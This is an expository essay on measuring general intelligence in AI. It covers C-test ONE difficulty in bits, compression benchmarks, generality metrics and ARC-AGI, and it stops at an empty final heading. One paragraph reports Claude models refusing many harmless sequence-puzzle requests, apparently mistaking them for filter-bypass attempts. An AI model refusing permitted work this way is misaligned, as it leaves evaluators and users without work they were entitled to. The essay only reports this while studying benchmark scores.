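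An n-bit test can cover every kind of computable problem only if its reference machine is universal. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) shows that language models are universal when they generate one token at a time and read back what they have written, even if their parameters are random. In practice their output length is limited, and Hernández-Orallo stops Qwen3-14B after at most 12,000 tokens.

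Counting the letters in a phrase would ignore how easy the phrase is to guess. Hernández-Orallo instead measures its cost by how improbable it is according to Qwen3-14B. A word with a probability of 1/8 costs three bits, since 1/8 is 2^-3, and the costs of successive words add up. Qwen3-14B reads the visible terms of the sequence first, so a phrase that they already suggest is cheap. The difficulty of an item is the lowest value, among all hints that lead Qwen3-14B to the right continuation, of

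cost of the hint in bits + log₂(number of tokens the model writes).

This is Levin complexity with a language model in place of the computer. It has the same form as the logarithm of Achille and Soatto's proper time, which divides the length of a solution by its probability. If Qwen3-14B can continue a sequence without a hint, only the second part remains, about 8 to 13 bits.

### From a rule to a difficulty

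A second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents the items. Hernández-Orallo's software gives it a theme and specifies how many retrievals (things to remember) and transformations (things to do to them) the rule should have. For item 0049, the theme was the months of the year, and the rule was to have one retrieval and three transformations. Gemini proposed taking the nth month, reversing its name, keeping the first three letters and appending n. January to May become yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4 and yam5.

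Gemini then validates the item by following the rule again several times in fresh sessions, without its earlier output. The item is kept only if the results agree. Here, all 71 terms matched.

Gemini then looks for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. One of its 16 rivals keeps the whole reversed name for months with fewer than five letters, so June gives enuj6 instead of enu6. Qwen3-14B is used to measure the length of each rival in bits. The shortest statement of the intended rule is 128.3 bits long, and the margin for rivals is 20.6 bits, the length of the shortest clause that adds an exception. A rival of 148.9 bits or less would therefore disqualify the item. The shortest rival, which lists the five visible terms and then continues with a constant, is 159.5 bits long, so the item is unquestionable after five terms.

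Finally, Qwen3-14B had to show that it could continue the sequence when given a hint. Hernández-Orallo calls this certification. The model saw the first five terms and had to produce the next 20.

| Hint | Cost (bits) | Tokens written | Correct terms out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| nth month | 38.4 | 6,000 | 4 |
| Month names reversed | 39.5 | 1,792 | 20 |
| English month names reversed | 44.2 | 2,496 | 20 |

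Without a hint, Qwen3-14B treated the letters as numbers and searched for differences between them. The hint "Month names reversed" was enough because the visible terms already show that each name keeps only three letters and gains a number. The hint is 39.5 bits long and the base-2 logarithm of 1,792 tokens is 10.8, so the difficulty is 50.3 bits. A search that tried hints according to their probability would need about 1.4 × 10^15 tokens to solve the problem. The true difficulty is probably a little lower, because the software never tried "Months reversed", which is 38.0 bits long and would probably have worked.

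The models taking the test saw the same five terms and had to give the next five. The six strongest models each succeeded in all three attempts. The most common mistake was to repeat the letters from the first five terms with new numbers: yra6, yra7, hcr8, lir9, yam10.

### How twelve models did

Gemini produced 151 items, of which 107 were valid. Of those, 71 were also unquestionable, and Qwen3-14B could certify 51 of the 71. The table gives each model's average over three attempts at the 71 unquestionable items. An attempt counts as correct only if all five terms are right. The last column comes from a curve that Hernández-Orallo fitted to each model's results on the 51 certified items.

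| Model | Share of items solved | Difficulty at which predicted success drops to one third (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 190 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 182 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 171 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 54% | 168 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 161 |
| GPT-5 nano | 38% | 131 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 123 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 105 |
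| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31% | 94 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 11 |

Models solved fewer of the harder items. The six strongest solved 98% of the items below 50 bits, about two thirds of those between 50 and 150 bits, 37% of those between 150 and 190, and 19% of those above 190. Across the 51 certified items, the rank correlation between difficulty and success is −0.79, where −1 would mean that success fell with every increase in difficulty. The test, a few dozen puzzles about sequences, also puts the models in much the same order as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many ordinary benchmarks. The rank correlation between the models' abilities on this scale and their scores on the index is +0.76, across the ten of the twelve models that the index includes.

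It is less clear that the theory explains the correlation. Leaving out the logarithm of the tokens only weakens the correlation from −0.79 to −0.78, and counting just the letters in the full statement of the rule that needs the fewest bits gives −0.70. Hernández-Orallo reports that 51 items are too few to separate his measure from most of the other complexity measures he tried. The case for measuring in bits is stronger when the reference machine is Phi-4-reasoning, another model with 14 billion parameters, because the letter counts then do much worse than the difficulty in bits. He keeps the logarithm because the theory requires it and because it may matter more in tasks that need much longer reasoning.

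### Items that defeat the strongest models

The hardest certified item has a difficulty of 380 bits. According to the fitted curves, GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed less than a third of the time from 190 to 380 bits, and the other models should do worse. Hernández-Orallo calls this range a "supra-intelligence window". A small model can certify items in this range because it is given the rule and only has to follow it, while the test-takers have to discover it.

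The window contains ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 27% of its attempts and solved two of the ten items in most of its attempts. With so few items, the true share it would solve in most attempts could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. On five of the items, every attempt by every model failed.

One 201-bit item begins with the symbols for hydrogen, helium, lithium, beryllium, carbon, oxygen, magnesium and sulphur, each followed by "pct fat". The rule keeps two numbers, starting with 1 and 3. At each step it prints the element whose atomic number is the smaller of the two, then doubles that number, subtracting 118 if the result is too large for the periodic table. GPT-5.6 Sol found the doubling and the limit of 118 but kept track of only one number, and made the same mistake in all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 was right every time, but it may not have found the rule. The test-takers saw 60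 terms, in which every block of eight elements eventually appears twice, so copying the last block gives the right answer.

Another item, 303 bits long, is themed on snooker. Its fourth term is "brown 71". Brown is worth 4 points, 4 × 4 is 16, 16 squared is 256, its digits add up to 13, adding 4 gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71 (the rule also halves even results). Nearly all the models continued the colours correctly, but none found the numbers in 36 attempts. Knowing snooker hardly helps, because although the words come from human culture, the rule is about as arbitrary as a long random program.

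Two of the ten items may be in the window by mistake. Their difficulty is high because the hints had to spell out lists such as the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved one in 78% of attempts and the other in 61%.

### How much depends on the set-up

C-test ONE measures difficulty in bits, but it isn't an n-bit test, because Gemini invents the items instead of drawing them at random. A score of 59% therefore applies only to this collection. An examiner could draw rules at random by sampling text from Qwen3-14B according to its probabilities. A phrase that takes c bits to encode would then come up about once in 2^c attempts. This would reproduce simplicity weighting, with human writing determining what is simple, but most of the text wouldn't describe a sequence.

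The original C-test could check every short program for rival rules that fit the same terms. C-test ONE can check only the programs that Gemini proposes and a few standard ones, and some ambiguous items remained. In one, the rule takes the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but the five visible terms are all below 10, so the ordinary Fibonacci sequence also fits and is simpler. Hernández-Orallo found three such items among the 51. Without them, the correlation between difficulty and success strengthens to −0.84.

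Refusals distort some of the scores. Without a backup model, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 requests, Claude Opus 5 refused 28 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused four. Hernández-Orallo guesses that the cryptic sequences triggered safety filters because they looked like attempts to bypass the filters. He therefore used versions that pass refused requests to another model. That model probably wrote about two fifths of the answers credited to Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1's place in the table partly reflects the other model's performance.

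Changing the reference machine changes the difficulties considerably. The item about reversed months has a difficulty of 50 bits for Qwen3-14B, 114 for Qwen3-8B and 128 for Phi-4-reasoning, because the latter two needed the whole rule as a hint. The correlation between difficulty and success is only −0.53 with Qwen3-8B as the reference machine, and −0.72 with Phi-4-reasoning. Neither could certify an item above 190 bits. Yet all three reference machines rank the twelve test-takers in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99.

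The test also uses only sequences, which are written in English and are mostly about Western subjects such as Michelin stars and the Gettysburg Address. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step and points out that other models could create versions for other languages and cultures.

### Writing the shortest program

A model can pass C-test ONE without stating the rule, but *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to write the rule as a program. The model receives a sequence of numbers and has to write the shortest program that prints it. One example has 74 numbers, which take up 592 bits. Three stretches of the sequence are evenly spaced, such as 110, 113, 116 and so on up to 173. A program that describes these stretches and lists the other numbers takes up 320 bits.

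The examiner can catch any wrong answer by running the program. A correct answer may still be improvable, because K is uncomputable and there is no general way to rule out a shorter program. Yoran and colleagues took their test sequences from Wikipedia text, human DNA, recorded speech and the output of random programs in a small language of their own. That language can repeat, reverse and interleave lists, but it has no recursion, so it isn't universal.

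The table shows how often a model's program printed the data correctly. Yoran and colleagues trained SeqCoder-8B on a million random programs in the small language.

| Data | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | SeqCoder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences from random programs | 44.7% | 33.3% | 92.5% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.2% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| DNA | 50.3% | 24.8% | 0.0% |
| Speech (8-bit audio) | 36.4% | 15.0% | 0.1% |

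GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Their correct programs also usually didn't compress the data. In a sample that Yoran and colleagues checked by hand, more than 95% of the correct programs for real data simply contained the data, compared with 20% of those for sequences from random programs, where there was a pattern to find.

SeqCoder-8B was trained on random programs in one small language. On sequences generated by such programs, its correct programs took up 44% less space than files from the standard compression tool gzip. But it almost never produced a correct program for real data.

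SuperARC, a 2026 test by Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Hector Zenil and colleagues, also treats compression as a sign of understanding. Its sequences increase in algorithmic complexity, and most are binary. According to Ozelim and Zenil, the test uses estimates of complexity to grade how well a model compresses a sequence into a rule and predicts how the sequence continues. The main finding, as Hernández-Orallo summarises it, is that language models asked for the pattern mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence".

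This doesn't surprise him, because few binary strings can be shortened much, so printing the string is often close to the best possible answer. Printing it is a real failure only if a clearly shorter program exists. He also objects that SuperARC uses a fixed list of sequences and doesn't exclude those with more than one plausible continuation, so a model could lose marks for a reasonable prediction.

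### Problems from a complete list of programs

Ozelim and Zenil's own benchmark, F-ICL, comes closer to an n-bit test. It draws on their list of all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. In one kind of task, a model gets a few inputs and outputs of a hidden program and must predict the output for a new input. In the other, it gets an output one symbol at a time and predicts probabilities for the next symbol.

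Because the list is complete, Ozelim and Zenil can calculate the best possible prediction for programs drawn with simplicity weighting. As with AIXI, programs that contradict the examples drop out and the rest keep their weights. If all the remaining programs print either 01 or 11, and those that print 01 have three times the total weight of those that print 11, the ideal predictor gives 01 a probability of 75%. On average, eight examples are enough for this predictor to give the correct answer a probability close to 100%.

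The researchers tested 105 configurations of language models with 0.8 billion to 675 billion parameters, along with leading commercial systems. The best answered 92% of the questions correctly, and larger models generally got more right. But of the 46 configurations whose probabilities were available, 45 gave probabilities further from the ideal predictor's than those of a trivial predictor that always gives 0, 1 and "end" equal chances. Larger models were no closer to the ideal. For every two tasks that an extra example helped the models solve, they began to fail one they had solved before. The ideal predictor has one such setback for every nine gains, and always recovers.

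These results don't prove that the models reason badly. The instructions state only that a single fixed program produced the examples, without describing the machine or the weights, so it may be reasonable for a model to answer as if the program were the kind people write. Ozelim and Zenil accept this, and call for an experiment that tells the models how the programs were generated. The 92% also isn't an estimate for all short programs, because Ozelim and Zenil selected learnable tasks and balanced them by output length.

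*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) reports a similar gap for 26 language model versions with up to 35 billion parameters. The paper's 177,591 programs produce sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. "Always print 1" has a description length of 3.58 bits, and a rule that works out each digit from the previous two takes 20.43 bits.

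One baseline for the models is a crude method that predicts each digit only from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that combines many methods and gives this one a tenth of the weight can never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, even the best model was 4.5 bits behind. The median model was 36.5 bits behind, so it gave the actual digits a probability about 100 billion times lower than the crude method did.

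Part of this loss arose because the models gave some probability to continuations that none of the programs could produce. That mistake has little to do with reasoning and is natural for a system that hasn't been given the list of possible symbols. Over 256 digits, the loss levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three models that came closest, as it would if they did combine methods but gave the crude one a smaller weight. For others, the loss kept growing. Zenil and colleagues don't extend their verdict to the leading commercial systems, which they describe as combining language models with explicit construction of programs and rules.

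### Is cultural knowledge contamination?

Hernández-Orallo disagrees with SuperARC mainly about what makes a problem fair. As he describes it, SuperARC treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination and uses binary strings to get rid of it, but he wants knowledge to count. His transformations roughly correspond to what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new, and his retrievals to crystallised intelligence, the ability to use what one has learned.

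One of his items alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, starting with "1 star, sweet, monday". The 13 visible terms include four tastes (sweet, sour, salty and bitter), and the next term is the fifth, umami. Several models worked out how the three lists interleave but then went back to sweet, while some weaker ones lost their place in the pattern. Qwen3-14B also went back to sweet when given the hint "basic tastes", but succeeded with "5 basic tastes", which adds less than one bit. So several models understood the pattern but got a single fact wrong, as would anyone who learned the traditional list of four tastes.

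This is a good argument for removing culture from a test of reasoning. A model may also recite a memorised list without inferring anything. But a solver that can't draw on what it knows lacks much of what makes people and language models useful. SeqCoder-8B's success with the language it was trained on shows that binary strings don't remove the advantage of prior experience either.

The results of C-test ONE suggest that knowledge isn't the main obstacle for current models. The number of retrievals requested for an item has a rank correlation of only −0.16 with success, compared with −0.60 for the number of transformations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of retrievals makes no difference. This may just be because strong models already know the lists, in which case the test hardly measures differences in their knowledge.

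Zenil and colleagues argue that using a black box, such as a compression program or a neural network, as the standard of simplicity hides the choice of reference machine rather than avoiding it, and that the black box may not even be universal. Their argument also applies to Qwen3-14B. The second objection is weak against a language model that can write out its reasoning, because such models have been proven universal. The first is more serious, because nobody can list the reasons why Qwen3-14B needs fewer bits for one phrase than for another, whereas anyone can inspect a machine with five instructions.

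Hernández-Orallo agrees that his difficulty values depend on the reference machine, and relies on his three machines producing similar rankings. But all three learned from human writing, so their agreement doesn't show that a test in a bare formal language would rank the models the same way. This could be tested by giving the same models both C-test ONE and a random sample of short programs, with a description of the machine that runs them.

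## Does a high score show generality?

A high score doesn't by itself show generality, because an average depends on how many problems a system solves, not which ones. Description length is also a poor guide to difficulty, so a system may score well on long problems by solving easy ones. Measuring how success changes with difficulty helps with both faults, but a test built around difficulty no longer covers all problems of n bits.

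### Two systems that solve half the problems

Suppose a test covers ten fields, such as mazes and number sequences. Each field has ten problems, one at each difficulty level from 1 to 10. A generalist solves the five easiest problems in every field. A specialist solves all ten problems in five of the fields and none in the others. Both score 50%, and a larger sample of problems would not separate them.

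Comparing results field by field would show whether a high score reflects generality, but the problems in an n-bit test are random programs that aren't grouped into fields. Someone would have to sort them, which would bring back the human choice that the test is meant to avoid.

Sorting questions into tasks can also mislead. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two agents and six tasks of four questions each. Both agents average 0.625. One scores something on every task, so its results vary little (a variance of 0.016), while the other fails two tasks completely (a variance of 0.203). The steadier agent looks more general, but it fails every question in one domain when the same questions are grouped into four domains instead of six tasks. The other agent does well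 on all the easy questions and fails on hard ones.

### Generality as a sharp fall

Any system with limited resources has to fail on some problems. If all problems are equally likely and equally rewarded, it does best to spend its resources on the problems that need the least. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore call a system fully general if it solves every problem up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is.

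Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that the system solves. The measure has four parts:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve.
- Moment: M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, which is larger when the successes are at higher difficulties.
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality: Γ = 1/S.

If a system solves every problem up to difficulty Ψ and none beyond it, M is Ψ²/2, the lowest value possible for that capability, so the spread is 0 and the generality is infinite. If the system instead failed an easy problem and solved a harder one, M and the spread would both rise.

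In the example, each level can be treated as a band one unit wide, so difficulty runs from 0 to 10. The generalist's curve is 1 up to difficulty 5 and 0 above it, which gives Ψ = 5, M = 12.5 and S = √(25 − 25) = 0. The specialist solves half the problems at every level, which gives Ψ = 5, M = 25 and S = √(50 − 25) = 5. Their capabilities are equal, but the specialist's generality is 0.2. On a normalised scale from −1 to 1, the generalist gets 1 and the specialist 0. A system that solved only the harder half of the problems would get −1.

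A perfectly general system is predictable, because if it solves a given problem, it also solves every easier one. But it isn't necessarily capable, since a program that solves only the easiest problem in each field has infinite generality, as does one that solves nothing. A generality score therefore means little without a measure of capability.

The formula also has no term for fields. A system that solved a random half of the problems at every level would score the same 0.2 as the specialist, although it neglects no field. And if the specialist's five fields contained the 50 easiest problems, the specialist would count as perfectly general.

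### People, programs and Q-learning

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to letter series from the original C-test, using results from 48 people and 12 programs. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions and did very well overall. Unlike an average score, the measure showed that they were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of this type but failed on easy series of other types.

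The mean normalised generality of 496 people who took a maze puzzle was 0.31. About 13% were below 0, which means they failed more on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

In the test that compared 20 people with Q-learning, the simple learning program, the two had similar capabilities, but Q-learning scored higher on generality. It did so because its success in those small environments followed the examiners' measure of complexity more closely than people's did. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that Q-learning has broader abilities than a person. A generality score applies only to the set of problems and the measure of difficulty used to calculate it.

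How general a program appears can depend on how difficulty is measured. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. When they based a flower's difficulty on how many similar flowers belonged to another species, more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32). When they based it on how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the correlation was +0.11, and a different program was the most general.

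### Averages and worst cases

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that AI evaluation should aim at generality and drop the notion of intelligence. They first define generality as expected performance,

E(M) = the average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q,

where f(t) is the score of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. By this definition the generalist and the specialist are equally general.

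Later in the same paper, they argue that the mean isn't enough, since one system may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. We then can't predict from the mean how each system would score if the mix of difficulties changed. The generalist would score 100% on a new test with only the five easier levels and 0% on one with only the five harder levels. The specialist would score 50% on both.

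Dhar and colleagues therefore add a spread, which they credit to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But their formula is different. It measures how far the difficulties of the solved problems lie from their own average h̄:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh.

The table applies both formulas to the 100 problems. A lower spread means higher generality.

| System | Score | Spread (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues) | Spread (Dhar and colleagues) |
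|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the easier half in every field | 50% | 0 | 3.2 |
| Solves everything in half the fields | 50% | 5 | 6.5 |
| Solves the harder half in every field | 50% | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Solves everything | 100% | 0 | 9.1 |

Under the formula from Dhar and colleagues, a system that fails every easy problem counts as just as general as one that solves them all, and a perfect system counts as the least general of the four. Their argument against relying on the mean is sound, but the original formula fits it better.

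A stricter approach is to look at the worst results. *General Intelligence* (2017), a chapter of the book *The Measure of All Minds*, discusses whether a single policy could be acceptable on every solvable task, meaning every task on which some policy with finite resources does well enough. This standard is useless for ranking real systems, because a system fails it by missing one problem.

A tail measure, which averages only the worst part of the results, is less drastic. In the worst fifth of the fields, the generalist scores 50% and the specialist 0%. The examiner has to fix the groups before the test, because the problems a system failed always form a group on which it scores 0. Measuring each group separately also takes more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring ten groups to within five points, with 95% confidence in all ten at once, takes about 1,200 problems per group, compared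 with 738 in total for a single overall average.

### A score that simple environments decide

The Legg-Hutter score deliberately gives simpler environments more weight. Alexander objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at 100 bits or below. An agent could therefore score close to the maximum and still fail in nearly every environment.

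The figure of 100 bits depends on the language. Hernández-Orallo works out the weights for languages in which programs consist of fixed-size characters and one character is reserved to mark the end. If every program defines a different problem, his formula implies that programs of up to 100 bits have 80% of the weight when characters are four bits long. With 12-bit characters, they have only 0.2%, and the limit has to rise to about 226,000 bits to cover 99%. Alexander's objection still holds with a different number, since in any language a finite set of environments has nearly all the weight.

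Capability avoids this dominance because every level of difficulty counts equally. A system that solves everything up to 200 bits of difficulty gets twice the score of one that stops at 100. But this only helps if the examiner can measure difficulty, and the length of the description is not an adequate measure.

### Short problems can be hard and long ones easy

Suppose a problem asks for a copy of a given 1,000-digit number. The description takes more than 3,300 bits, but a program of perhaps 20 bits could do the copying in about 1,000 steps. Another problem shows the 100-bit output of a short scrambling program and asks for the 100-bit input. This might take 300 bits to describe, yet if the scrambling has no weakness, a solver can do little better than guess. (The machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture is almost as short.)

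Hernández-Orallo proposes measuring a problem's difficulty by its simplest adequate solution. A policy is adequate if its expected result, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 1 − ε, where the examiner chooses the tolerance ε. Each adequate policy is scored by adding its length to log₂ of its running time, as in Levin complexity, and the lowest score is the problem's difficulty.

The copying problem has a difficulty of about 20 + 10 = 30 bits. For the scrambled string, the policy with the lowest sum of length and log running time is a program that contains the answer and prints it. This program is perhaps 110 bits long and runs for about 2^7 steps, so the difficulty is about 117 bits. The problem with the much shorter description is therefore harder by 87 bits, and universal search would need about 2^87 times as long to solve it.

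The difficulty measure has to count running time as well as the policy's length. Universal search is a short program that can solve every solvable checker problem, so if only length counted, no such problem could have a difficulty greater than that program's length, and the scrambled string would seem easy.

The tolerance also matters. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) describes a test in which a dolphin had to choose the panel with fewer dots. Choosing at random is right half the time, so the task is trivial with a tolerance of 0.5. Choosing the panel with less black on it might be right 80% of the time, which is enough with a tolerance of 0.2. A stricter tolerance would require the solver to compare the numbers of dots.

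This kind of difficulty concerns the search for a method, while computational complexity concerns how long the method takes to run. A computer can sort a list quickly, but discovering how to sort from a few examples may take a long search. Hernández-Orallo counts the whole search, including the steps taken to try out and verify candidate policies. If luck affects the results, verification takes repeated trials, which add to the difficulty.

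### What grading by solutions changes

An n-bit test draws the problem first. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, describes a method that works in the opposite direction:

1. Draw a level of difficulty, with all levels in the chosen range equally likely.
2. Draw a solution of that difficulty, again with equal chances.
3. Draw a problem for which this solution is adequate, with simpler problems more likely.

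Limiting the test to a range of difficulty removes many of the useless environments from a random sample. An environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does has almost no difficulty, and one that never gives any reward has infinite difficulty, so both fall outside the range.

The choice of language also matters less. Replacing combinatory logic with lambda calculus could shrink a problem's weight by a factor of up to 2^124, but it would raise the difficulty by at most about 124 bits if the interpreter is fast. That is still a large shift, since GPT-5.6 Sol's predicted success drops to one third at 190 bits. The last step of the method also weights problems by simplicity within each level, so some of the old dependence on the language remains.

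The test is as formal as before, but it no longer covers all problems of n bits. A copying problem of 3,300 bits could appear next to a 50-bit puzzle of the same difficulty, and most n-bit strings would never appear. The examiner also can't be sure that they have found the simplest solution, so each difficulty is only an upper limit, and a clever solver may find a simpler solution. Hernández-Orallo accepts that preparing such a test takes far more computation than drawing random programs, but he thinks it is worthwhile because the test-taker would otherwise have to do thousands of uninformative tasks.

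So far the evidence for grading by solutions is modest. In C-test ONE, the models' success had a stronger rank correlation with the effort needed to find the continuation (−0.79) than with the complexity of the whole sequence (−0.69). But the test has few items, and the improbability of the visible terms, which ignores the solution, had a correlation of −0.68. The small games that Hernández-Orallo wants to grade by their solutions would test the idea better, since a game with very few rules may need a complicated strategy.

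### Which claims the scores support

The table gives invented results and the strongest claim that each would justify.

| Result | Claim |
|---|---|
| 40% of random 300-bit problems | The system would solve about 40% of new problems drawn in the same way from the same language |
| A Legg-Hutter score of 0.4 | The system's expected reward is 0.4 if simplicity weighting determines which environment it meets |
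| At least 40% in each of ten groups fixed in advance | The system has no serious gap that coincides with one of these groups |
| A capability of 100 bits and a spread of 5 | The system solves most problems well below 100 bits of difficulty and few well above |
| A capability of 100 bits and a spread of 80 | The system solves many problems, but their difficulty is a poor guide to which ones |

If success falls off in the shape of a normal distribution, the spread is the standard deviation. A system with a capability of 100 and a spread of 5 would then solve about 98% of problems at 90 bits and 2% at 110. A system with the same capability but a spread of 80 might instead solve 61% of the problems at every level up to 164 bits. To call a system general, an examiner would need its capability, spread and results by group, since a specialist in easy fields can have a spread of 0.

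## Should the problems come from the human world instead?

Drawing the problems from the human world makes a score easier to interpret, because people can take the same test and the tasks resemble things they care about. But the set of problems then depends on human choices and usually includes only problems people can solve. ARC-AGI, the best-known test of this kind, has both the advantage and the drawbacks. In 2026 the best score on its newest version rose from below 1% to 100% in little more than eight months, and its makers are already preparing a replacement. Other researchers generate a huge set of problems but restrict it to games, or to goals within a single environment.

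### Generality within a scope

François Chollet, then at Google, makes the fullest case for human problems in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every agent on one absolute scale. He argues that a system is general only relative to a range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range researchers can currently assess meaningfully.

He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so if a large group took many different sports tests, the results should show a general factor, as intelligence test results do. But the fittest person alive couldn't function on Venus. The sports tests include only things that human bodies can do, and intelligence tests include only tasks that people can understand. The general factor therefore can't show that human intelligence would carry over to other kinds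 of task.

A small change can turn a problem people solve well into one they solve badly. Given a few points on a flat map, people quickly find a round trip that is close to the shortest possible. Asked for the longest trip instead, they do worse than the very simple method of always going to the farthest remaining point. In a formal language, these two problems might differ by only a few bits, so there would be no reason for an n-bit test to favor the one that suits people.

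Simplicity weighting already deals with Chollet's argument from the no-free-lunch theorem, which leaves his argument about value. He calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective", and says we wouldn't recognise a system as intelligent if its scope didn't overlap with ours. This is a good reason to care more about human tasks, but it doesn't make other scopes meaningless, including that of the n-bit test, which is exactly defined.

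### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's other objection, which applies to any test that measures only skill, is that developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or giving it unlimited practice. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game with a good action for each, then play by copying the action from the most similar stored situation. With enough stored situations it would play very well, but it could hardly cope with anything unlike them.

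The n-bit test is vulnerable to this problem because anyone who knows the language can generate unlimited practice problems. SeqCoder-8B succeeded on random programs because of this kind of practice, and its success didn't carry over to real data. Chollet wants tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system.

He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much it has practised. In his formal version, the system studies a task and then produces a "skill program", a frozen set of abilities that has to handle new situations without further learning. The main terms are:

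- **Task value:** how much the examiner cares about success at a task. It is zero for tasks that don't matter to people, if the aim is to measure human-like intelligence.
- **Scope:** all tasks with a value above zero that the system could learn to do well enough.
- **Priors:** the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system contains before it starts.
- **Experience:** the relevant new information that the system receives during training, as a fraction of the solution's length. Information that it fails to absorb counts again when it comes up again.
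- **Generalization difficulty:** the share of the solution that neither the initial system nor the simplest program that fits the training examples provides.

For each task, the formula divides the generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. It then averages the results over the possible courses of training and over the tasks in the scope, giving more valuable tasks more weight.

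Suppose three systems reach the same skill at a task whose shortest adequate solution has 1,000 bits. The first starts with 300 of those bits, gets another 300 from the training examples, and has to work out the remaining 400, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.67. The second starts with the same 300 bits but learns more slowly and needs to receive the information from the examples twice, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.44. The third has 900 bits built in by its developers, which leaves at most 100 to work out, so its ratio can't exceed 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11.

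Nobody can calculate these quantities in general, because they are based on Kolmogorov complexity. They also depend on a reference machine, which Chollet assumes is fixed. He weights tasks by value instead of simplicity, but he still measures knowledge and difficulty using program lengths.

The definition also conflicts with the C-test's approach to fairness. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner knows that −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. A very short rule labels only positive numbers true, but the next case, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly. Chollet concludes that a system has to keep information that the simplest explanation would discard. In a C-test, by contrast, the simplest rule for the visible terms always gives the right continuation. Taken literally, Chollet's formula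 assigns such an item a generalization difficulty of zero, so solving it would add nothing to a system's intelligence.

### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), applies the definition without calculating a value from it. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then make the same change to a new grid. Showing only a few examples limits the solver's experience with the task, and keeping the final test tasks secret makes it harder for developers to prepare for them.

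To make priors comparable, the tasks rely only on what some psychologists call Core Knowledge, assumptions people seem to be born with. These concern objects (which hold together and don't vanish), agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry such as inside and outside. The tasks avoid language and even learned symbols such as arrows.

Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors shouldn't take such a test. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so by that rule they probably shouldn't take it, but they have become the main systems that do.

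Scores on the first two versions took time to rise. During the 2024 competition, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs the tests. ARC-AGI-2 was harder for machines, although people with no training could solve every task. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

Scores on both versions are now close to the maximum. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In the results of December 4, 2026, the researcher Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. Chen's system had no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal,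 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small is unlikely to have broad abilities, so a moderate score on these puzzles isn't good evidence of generality.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

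The score depends on both success and the number of actions taken. ARC Prize linked this to Chollet's definition by describing intelligence as the rate at which a player converts information from the environment into useful behaviour. According to The Decoder, the score squares a player's efficiency, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for a level.

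### How models caught up on ARC-AGI-3

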